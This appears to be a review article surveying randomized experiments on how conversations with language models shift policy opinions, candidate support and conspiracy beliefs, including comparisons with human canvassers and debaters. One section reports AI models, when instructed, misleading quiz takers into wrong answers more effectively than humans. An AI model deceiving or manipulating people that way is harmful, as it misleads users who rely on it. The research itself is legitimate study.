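# Experimental evidence that AI conversations durably change moral and political attitudes

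## What do these experiments measure, and what counts as lasting change?

Since 2023, psychologists and political scientists have run randomized experiments to test whether a conversation with a language model changes what people think. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent text. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a model to argue for a position, have a participant chat with it for a few minutes, and then compare that participant's opinion with those of people who had no such chat. Most of these experiments concern political policies, while fewer deal with election candidates, conspiracy theories or moral questions. In a minority of studies, researchers questioned the same participants again days, weeks or months later.

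Those return visits matter because an opinion that shifts for ten minutes and then reverts is of little use to a political campaign. Nor should it much worry anyone who fears such campaigns or who wants to think through their own values with an AI system's help. But measuring how much of the change lasted is harder than it looks, partly because researchers first have to settle what changed.

### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and judgements

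"Violent crime fell last year" is a factual belief, which evidence can show to be true or false. "The government should hire more police" expresses a policy attitude. Warmth towards a candidate and an intention to vote for her are candidate preferences. "It is wrong to punish one person harshly in order to frighten others" is a moral judgement, because it is about what is right, regardless of what any government decides.

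People can change their minds about one of these without changing their minds about another. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) gave Americans identical figures showing small declines in unemployment and inflation, and mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress in the question. The answers "got better", "stayed about the same" and "got worse" were scored on a 100-point scale, and respondents rated the same figures 5 to 10 points less favourably when the question mentioned the party they opposed. So people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about how to interpret them. They can also change their view of a policy without changing a related moral view. Someone who learns about wrongful convictions may turn against the death penalty and still think that murderers deserve to die. Another person may turn against it because they no longer think murderers deserve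 to die. Both would give the same answer to a survey question about abolition.

The wording of a question can also hide a change. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), volunteer and staff canvassers went door to door in Miami and talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. The voters became warmer towards transgender people, yet surveys three days and three weeks later found no difference between them and a comparison group in support for a law against discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the comparison group did not know the word "transgender". From the sixth week they defined it in the question, and a gap of 0.36 points appeared on a scale from −3 to +3.

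Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, use a distinction from Hovland and colleagues: an opinion is a person's usual response to a specific question, while an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid something. By that definition, the experiments mostly record opinions, as positions on a slider. Researchers nevertheless call them attitudes, which is harmless as long as nobody assumes that a slider position predicts behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match.

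### The standard design

Nearly all of these studies are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different conditions within a survey. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that, because assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers reflect the difference in treatment plus random noise.

The procedure varies little between research teams. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, and received one political issue at random. They then answered three questions about that issue on scales from 0 to 100 and wrote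 a few lines explaining their answer. Participants randomly assigned to the main treatment group next chatted by text with a model instructed to persuade them. These chats lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then answered the same three questions again. In the first of their three studies, the team also contacted participants a month later.

The choice of issues affects how far attitudes can move. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support for their first set, because someone who starts at 97 out of 100 can rise by at most three points.

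Experiments that measure participants' attitudes before and after a conversation still need a control group, because answers drift without any persuasion. Writing down one's reasons can sharpen or soften an opinion, and a month of news can shift everybody's views. The control group drifts in the same way, so subtracting its average change removes the drift. Some teams give their control group no conversation. Others have an AI chat with the control group about something unrelated, which also removes any effect of a pleasant ten-minute chat with an AI. Canvassing researchers use the second method too. For example, Broockman and Kalla's comparison group had a conversation about recycling.

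### The two quantities

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers after the conversation:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{average}_{\text{AI}} - \text{average}_{\text{control}}$$

Researchers usually adjust this for the first ratings as well, which makes the estimate more precise. The retention share compares the effect at the follow-up with the immediate one:

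$$\text{retention share} = \frac{\text{persuasive effect at follow-up}}{\text{immediate persuasive effect}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, for people who completed all three surveys.

| Average agreement (0–100) | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 50 | 60 | 57 |
| Control conversation | 50 | 52 | 53 |

The immediate persuasive effect is 60 − 52 = 8 points. A month later it is 57 − 53 = 4 points, so the retention share is 4/8, or 50%. In the top row alone, the gain shrinks from 10 points to 7, which would give a retention share of 70%. That figure is wrong because part of the gain is drift that also occurred in the control group.

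Suppose the immediate effect among all the original participants, including those who never came back, had been 10 points. Dividing 4 by 10 gives 40%. This figure differs from the first only because it divides the follow-up effect among people who returned by the immediate effect among everyone. This is why Hackenburg and colleagues computed durability only among participants who had answered both times. The ratio is also uncertain. If the 4-point follow-up effect has a margin of error of 2 points either way, the share retained from an immediate effect of 8 points could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, even before counting the uncertainty in the immediate effect.

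Both quantities are averages over people. An effect of 8 points could mean that everybody moved 8 points, or that one person in five moved 40 and the rest did not move. A retention share of 50% could also mean either that half the people reverted completely or that all of them reverted halfway.

Many papers instead report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The same difference in points can give a different d on each question, because the spread differs. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of about 27 after the conversation, so an effect of 8 points would be a d of 0.3. On a question with a standard deviation of 16, the same 8 points would be a d of 0.5.

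In most AI studies, a "percentage point" (pp) means one point on the 0–100 scale of agreement, whereas in election research it usually means one person in a hundred switching sides. An average shift of 8 points on the agreement scale therefore does not imply that 8% of people changed their minds.

### What can go wrong

Participants may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, which social scientists call a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for this in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. They repeated well-known experiments and told some participants, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no detectable difference to the results. Paying participants to confirm the hypothesis sometimes did, though not when they pooled all the experiments. Mummolo and Peterson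 acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out demand effects.

This reassurance seems to carry over only partly to AI conversations. Mummolo and Peterson argue that participants in ordinary survey experiments struggle to guess the purpose, since each of them sees one version of the material inside a longer survey. The purpose is easier to guess for a participant who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for rent control and who then sees the same questions about rent control again. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives another explanation of the null result in its title. People who type seven replies to a chatbot are presumably paying attention, so inattention would protect these studies less.

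Some evidence counts against the idea that participants change their answers to please the researchers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, whereas participants trying to please should have moved at least as far once they knew the aim. The disclosure concerned the chatbot's purpose, though, which is not quite the same as the researchers' hypothesis. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019), canvassers who only made arguments about unauthorized immigrants had no detectable effect on voters, while canvassers who also exchanged personal stories with voters did have one. If politeness towards the researchers were producing the results, the arguments alone should have had some effect too.

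Dropout can also bias the results. If people annoyed by the chatbot quit halfway, those who remain look persuaded, and random assignment at the start cannot correct for that. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. They reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the key results held. Losses before a follow-up are typically much larger. Of the 501 Miami voters who came to the door, 385 answered the survey at three months. Calculating the retention share only from people who answered both surveys makes the initial and later effects comparable, but it does not remove the bias if persuaded people are more likely to return than unpersuaded ones, or if the treatment and control groups lose different sorts of people.

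Regression to the mean affects any study that selects participants by their answers. A rating reflects partly a settled view and partly that day's mood or an accidental error. If researchers select only people who rated a conspiracy theory at 90 or above and ask them again an hour later, the average will probably fall even if nothing happened in between, because some of them gave a higher rating than usual the first time. A control group selected in the same way falls by the same amount, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's removes the error. The error returns if researchers follow only the participants who moved most after the conversation. Some of their later movement towards the middle is noise, though it looks like fading persuasion.

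Finally, participants may remember their first rating and stick to it so as to look consistent, which would make the measured effect too small. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six political-science experiments with 13,163 respondents and varied whether people answered the key question once or twice. Asking twice made the effects slightly smaller, but they still recommend it in most cases because it makes the estimates much more precise. They cite an earlier estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people with a single rating and only 200 to 600 with two. At a follow-up, though, memory could make a change look more lasting than it is, because participants who recall the answer they gave right after the conversation may repeat it. That is a reason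 to trust a follow-up after months more than one after days.

### What a follow-up can settle

A change counts as lasting if the treatment group still differs from the control group at a stated interval after the conversation. Effects measured after ten days and after four months might both be called "durable", but they are different findings, and neither shows whether the change will persist for a year.

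A change that is still present at a follow-up a month later is unlikely to come from a passing mood or a feeling of owing the chatbot something. Follow-ups are weaker evidence against demand effects, since the same researchers typically ask the same questions again, sometimes after a debriefing. Broockman and Kalla took unusual care to limit these effects. They presented their surveys as a general university poll, placed the relevant questions among dozens of others, and checked the responses for signs of suspicion and found none.

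Persistence alone does not show that an opinion is robust, because a participant may have heard no opposing argument in the meantime. Broockman and Kalla tested robustness separately by showing voters a real attack advertisement at six weeks. Support for the law fell in both the treatment and comparison groups, but the gap between them remained. A follow-up also cannot show how a change lasted. The arguments themselves may have had a lasting effect, or the conversation may have led people to read more, and the reading sustained the change. When a follow-up finds no significant effect, the sample may have become too small to detect one.

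### Yardsticks from advertising and canvassing

Research on human persuasion helps put the 8 points in context. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The comparison group watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, the campaign advertisements moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. (The later *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects eight errors but does not change either average.) Such effects also tend to fade quickly, according to the research that Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) summarize.

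Good canvassing does better. The Miami conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", and the increase in acceptance lasted at least three months. Effects were smaller in the 2019 experiments, which included 6,869 voters. When canvassers exchanged stories with voters about immigration, the overall effect was a d of 0.08, and the average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. On policy views alone, d was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The retention share was therefore roughly 70%, although the dip and recovery suggest that this figure is noisy.

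These averages include people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who did enter the conversation, Kalla and Broockman estimate an overall effect on immigration attitudes of d = 0.12. This is the fairer comparison for AI studies, where nearly everyone has the conversation. With a standard deviation of 27, it would come to about 3 points out of 100. The conversion is crude, and the settings differ in ways that favour the AI. A canvasser turns up unannounced to discuss an issue on which people tend to hold firm views, whereas a participant in an AI study has signed up for a paid survey and may have barely thought about the issue before.

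## How far does one conversation move political opinions, and do skilled humans do better?

In the earliest experiments with language models, participants read a short argument rather than having a conversation. Researchers compared the effect of arguments written by a model with that of arguments written by people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai et al., 2025) tested two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using messages of fewer than 200 words on policies such as gun control. The AI-written messages changed attitudes about as much as the human-written ones.

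That left open whether a model would be more persuasive if it could reply. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this on controversial issues in US politics and found that interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one. But a difference of 3 points out of 100 is only about 0.11 standard deviations. If a study needs 1,000 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs more than 3,000 to detect one of 0.11. Two papers published in December 2025 had samples large enough to look for effects of this size.

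### Opinions on policies

Hackenburg and colleagues published the larger of the two in *Science*. Its three studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357. The 19 models ranged from small open-source ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable available in May 2025.

The team also used 707 policy positions, covering far more issues than earlier researchers had. Ten came straight from polls by the company YouGov. For the rest, the researchers collected topics from YouGov's website, had GPT-4o write further positions (half left-leaning, half right-leaning) on 15 main areas of British politics, and threw out the unclear or awkward ones. With this many positions, a large effect is unlikely to mean just that the researchers picked topics on which people are easily moved, as it might with three or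 four issues.

On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the AI's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with that position, the effect was 15.2 points. Both averages include more and less persuasive AIs, because the researchers deliberately varied the model, its training and its instructions. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version moved them 8.6 points.

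To measure what the conversation itself added, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of chatting with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the message achieved 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%. (The first looks slightly low, as 2.9 is 48% of 6.1, but nothing much depends on it.)

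So conversation does help, contrary to what Argyle and colleagues' results suggested, although a single paragraph achieves about two-thirds of the effect. The remaining third may not come from the back-and-forth, because a participant who chats for nine minutes also reads much more than 200 words. To separate the effect of interaction from that of length, researchers would have to give another group a fixed text as long as a typical conversation.

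The paper's most quoted figure is an estimate for a hypothetical system optimized for persuasion in every way the researchers tested. They used a statistical model to predict how far each combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal data would shift opinions, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The observed effect in those conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

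Picking the best 500 out of tens of thousands would normally exaggerate the effect, because some conversations look good by luck. The researchers guarded against this by making the prediction for each conversation from data that excluded it. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of what the best available combinations achieved in 2025, though later models could exceed it. But it rests on just 500 conversations, and the figure for opponents rests on only some of those, so both are much less certain than the overall averages.

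### Candidates and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) examines elections, where one would expect people to be harder to persuade. *Nature* published it with a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by the political communication researchers Vargiu and Nai (2025).

More than 2,300 participants in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed it to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. According to Vargiu and Nai, support for the candidate the AI argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. Conversations about a candidate's policies had more effect than those about personality.

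An effect of 2 to 3 points is large by the standard of presidential campaigns. The 2016 advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved candidates' favourability by a little over 1 point on the same scale. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, since watching an advertisement takes less time and attention than typing three replies. A campaign can also show an advertisement to millions of people who would never agree to discuss the election with a chatbot.

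The second American experiment took place in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding on a ballot initiative to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effect reached double digits, several times what the same method achieved for Harris and Trump and close to the average in the British policy experiments. This is probably because few people had a settled opinion on psychedelics, while nearly everyone had one on Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on human campaigns which also found that voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. This suggests that the large effects on policy questions are a poor guide to how many votes an AI could shift in a presidential race, though they may be more informative about referendums and about local contests that hardly anyone follows.

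The team later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 national elections. These matter because an effect found only in the United States might have depended on its two-party system or on two unusually famous candidates. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that dialogues in all three countries "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions".

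Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from the journal's publisher (Nature Asia (2025)). Knowing this may have made them more resistant, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more persuasive. But unlike most voters, they had agreed to hear the AI's arguments, so the effect might be smaller outside the experiments.

### Why opponents move further than supporters

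In both papers, the AI had more effect on people who disagreed with it than on people who already agreed. This is partly because supporters who start near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Including them in the sample therefore lowers the average effect, even if they find the AI's argument just as convincing.

Supporters have probably also heard the best arguments for their own side. A Trump voter may know a lot about why people vote for Trump but little about Harris's policies, so a chatbot arguing for Harris can tell him more that is new. This fits the finding that conversations about policy worked better than those about personality, though neither paper shows directly that novelty is the cause.

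Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation because comparing opponents who talked with the AI to opponents in the control group cancels it out.

This pattern fits poorly with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people mainly use facts to defend their own camp's views. If those theories were right about conversations like these, opponents should have been the hardest to move. However, opponents can move a long way without switching sides, since someone who goes from 15 to 30 still disagrees.

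### Paid persuaders and the early comparisons

None of this shows that AI is unusually persuasive, because a person arguing by text for nine minutes might do just as well. Testing that requires human persuaders who have the same setting and audience as the AI, and some reason to try hard.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared GPT-4 with human opponents in short debates, but the human debaters had no financial reason to win. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (often cited under the name of Schoenegger, another of its joint lead authors). Participants answered a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner had to argue for one of two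 answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

Quiz takers picked the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. They would have chosen many of those answers anyway, so accuracy is easier to interpret. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice raised accuracy to 82.4% when it came from Claude and to 78.0% when it came from a human. Misleading advice from Claude lowered accuracy to 55.1%, about twice the drop caused by misleading advice from humans, which lowered it to 62.4%.

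Claude's lead over the humans shrank as the quiz went on, however. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly a point with each further one, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer, so quiz takers may have learned to distrust it. In a follow-up study with DeepSeek v3, the overall difference from humans could have been due to chance, though DeepSeek was still better at misleading people. That comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the human persuaders from the first study instead of randomly assigning participants to a human or to DeepSeek.

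These were mostly questions of fact, and the quiz takers had no political commitments about them. The humans also do not seem to have tried very hard, despite the bonuses. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined studies that compared AI and human persuaders directly. They searched for studies up to May 2025, found 112 different records, and kept the seven that made this comparison and reported enough statistics to be combined. The seven studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues, had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 separate estimates.

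On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, was 0.02 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 27, even the top of that range would put AI only about 2.5 points ahead.

The individual estimates varied, though, and Hölbling and colleagues calculate that about three-quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. AI did better than humans in some settings and worse in others, and these differences roughly cancelled out in this collection of studies, so the average of zero does not mean that AI and humans are generally equal.

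### Debating champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison. The study, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Software randomly matched each arriving participant with a human persuader, a persuading AI, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all told to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

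To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and those who shifted opinions most advanced to the next round. The 87 who went on to the main experiment came from roughly the top tenth. The researchers also recruited 132 ordinary members of the public.

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose which policy positions to argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research, and practised on real participants. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win £1,000.

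| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were about one and a half times as persuasive as ordinary people, and the debaters did slightly better than the winners. But the AI beat every group by much more than the statistical error of about 1.5 points either way. It moved opinions by around 13 points, compared with an average of 9.4 points in the *Science* experiments. Newer models and better instructions probably explain part of the difference. The choice of issues may also explain part of it, because everyone argued the positions that the debaters had expected to argue most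 persuasively.

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans. Some would have crossed the midpoint anyway, especially those who started close to it, so the difference of 16.5 percentage points is more informative than the 48%.

The coaching was designed to let the debaters learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their own conversations to see how far each one had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. They then returned to the same issues with the same financial incentives.

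After the coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made more factual claims in each conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so the true gain could be zero. They trailed the AI in the same round by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it. (The table gives the earlier gap as 4.6 points because that figure pools all three policy experiments.) Since the debaters improved by only about 1 point, the rest of the narrowing presumably comes from the AI doing slightly worse the second time. Eight hours is not long, though, and a debater who spent a year practising against an AI might gain more.

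Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, came out 4 points below the AI. This is limited evidence because most persuaders held between 8 and 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability well, and with so little data the method pulls every estimate towards the group's average. When the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If the persuaders were all as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16. So people who can reliably match the AI in this setting are rare, if they exist.

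The results do not support another possible explanation, that the human persuaders lost because they copied the AI's fact-heavy style and neglected what people do better. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. The AI still led by 6.0 points when compared with these conversations, which worked no better than the fact-heavy ones.

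The British experiment also provides a check on the earlier comparison with door-to-door canvassing. Its canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, while Kalla and Broockman's shifted attitudes on immigration by the equivalent of about 3 points among people who entered the conversation. The two studies used different canvassers and issues, and Kalla and Broockman waited at least a week before measuring. Even so, a good part of the apparent gap between AI and canvassing seems to come from the setting, in which paid volunteers answer the questions immediately after a long chat. When both worked in that setting, the AI led the canvassers by 5.9 points.

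That setting did not particularly suit the humans, however. Professional canvassers usually talk to people face to face, but here they had to type. The software blocked copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, and it did not let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers. All the conversations were also between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might not have the same advantage over a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. The result therefore covers only text conversations with strangers, though a great deal of online political argument takes that form.

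### Why earlier studies found a tie

The two bodies of evidence appear to conflict. A lead of 4 to 8 points is roughly 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, entirely above the range that Hölbling and colleagues estimated. The quality of the human persuaders cannot explain the difference, because the earlier studies mostly used ordinary people or ready-made texts, and the AI should, if anything, have outperformed them more easily.

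The task the AI was given is a more likely explanation. Seven of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis compare single written messages. Someone who has time to write and polish 200 words is at little disadvantage against an AI that produces them instantly. In a live chat, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

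The models have also improved, and the meta-analysis cannot separate these two explanations. All five of its estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from single messages, and all three for Claude come from conversations. Analyzed separately, neither format nor model made a significant difference. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed format, model and subject together, conversation appeared to give AI a large advantage, but GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that 12 estimates are too few for such an analysis. The experiment with the slowed-down AI is much better evidence because it changed the length and speed of the messages while keeping the comparison between AI systems randomized.

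Some of the earlier studies also set tasks the models were weaker at, or measured something other than persuasion. Two of the estimates come from a study in which GPT-4 wrote stories about health, and Hölbling and colleagues observe that human messages tended to be more vivid and emotionally engaging. Two more come from a study that asked people how effective they found pro-vaccination messages. As Bai and colleagues point out, people can think well of a message without changing their minds.

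## Can conversations with an AI weaken or create belief in conspiracy theories?

Experiments on policy opinions are a poor test of whether an AI is more persuasive when it is right, because most policy questions have no correct answer. Conspiracy theories are a better test. A conspiracy theory is a claim that people secretly worked together to cause some event, and although a few are true, most of the widely circulated ones are false.

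Conspiracy beliefs are also a hard test of persuasion in general. According to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), their persistence despite counter-evidence had led to the view that they serve deep psychological needs. For example, someone may find it more comforting to think that a secret society runs the world than that nobody does, and facts about the society don't meet that need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected a simpler explanation. Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, so most of them may never have met anyone who could answer theirs. They tested this idea in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science*.

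### Arguing with believers

The original paper studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), participants first rated 15 well-known theories, including one about a UFO landing at Roswell. They then described a theory they found convincing and explained why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and the participant rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100.

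The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the believers to discuss their theory with the model and the other 40% to a control conversation, for example about whether cats are better than dogs. In the discussions of the theories, the model responded to the participant's own evidence over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, because it doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The model replied that the fuel burns at up to 1,832°F, and that steel weakens enough at that temperature for a building to collapse. Afterwards, everyone rated their statement again.

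Ratings fell by 21% among people who had discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. In a second experiment, which asked about the beliefs less directly, the falls were 19.4% and 2.9%. These are percentages of the starting rating, so a rating of 80 that fell by 21% would end at about 63. The small falls in the control groups show that regression to the mean explains little of the result, even though the researchers had selected people for their high ratings.

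About 27% of those who discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint of the scale. A person who goes from 60 to 45 has only become unsure, so MIT Sloan overstates the result when it says these participants "disavowed" the theory. The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out to the Los Angeles Times that most participants still believed their theory after a polite and well-informed rebuttal.

Participants also became more sceptical of the 15 theories they had rated at the start, although the conversation dealt with only one. Their belief in the theory they discussed was still lower two months later.

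A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that 99.2% were true, 0.8% (one claim) were misleading and none were false. With a sample of that size, the actual rate of false claims could still be as high as 2%.

GPT-4 Turbo sometimes weakened a belief without citing specific facts about the event. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints a conversation with someone who thought that aliens had appeared at a Miami mall, because so many police officers had turned up for what the media called a fight among teenagers. The model, which had no inside knowledge of the incident, suggested that police often respond in force until they know what is going on, that videos can mislead, and that a real alien would have attracted worldwide attention. The participant's belief fell from 78 to 12, far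 more than the average.

### Does this refute the view that the beliefs meet a need?

Eight minutes of counter-evidence substantially weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and even people who called the theory central to their worldview moved somewhat. If these beliefs mainly served psychological needs, the counter-evidence should have had almost no effect. So the strong version of that view, that evidence makes no difference, looks wrong.

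The data fit fairly well with a weaker claim, that people's needs make a belief harder to shift but not immovable. The effect was smaller among people for whom the theory was central. Nautilus quotes the researcher Kerem Oktar, who argues that some beliefs tie people to their family, religion or political group. Giving up such a belief can strain those relationships, and he would not expect information alone to have a large effect on it. A private chat with an AI carries less of that risk, since nobody else needs to know that the participant changed their mind. A harder test would be whether the participant would admit the change to friends.

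In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Bonnefon and Bago asked whether conspiracy theorists would engage with such a chatbot at all. Rand thinks they would, because many are not embarrassed by their beliefs, and he suggests inviting them through conspiracy forums or search advertisements. The 2024 experiments cannot settle this, because everyone in them had already signed up and was paid to take part.

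### The correction and the repeat experiments

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In September 2026 they released the corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and a reduction that was still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original version, so some may change slightly.

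A new experiment by other researchers is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). This matters because most of the other replications come from overlapping groups of researchers. For example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand all worked on the study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

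Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people were persuaded because they regard a machine as neutral, a possibility that The Decoder raised in *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds*. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 participants talked with a model that argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. This made no difference to the effect, as Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, so the messages do not need a special trust in machines to work. A real expert might still do less well, because they would have to come up with the messages themselves.

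Rand told Nieman Lab that the method worked just as well in a follow-up study in which participants knew the AI would try to talk them out of their belief. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, however, reports that disclosing persuasive intent weakened persuasion. It is not clear why the results differ.

Conspiracy theories are harder to address when the event is so recent that hardly any evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the other about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Some participants discussed their suspicions with a model, others read a list of the known facts, and the control group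 talked with the model about something else. Compared with the control group, the conversations about participants' suspicions lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. Compared with the fact list, they lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points.

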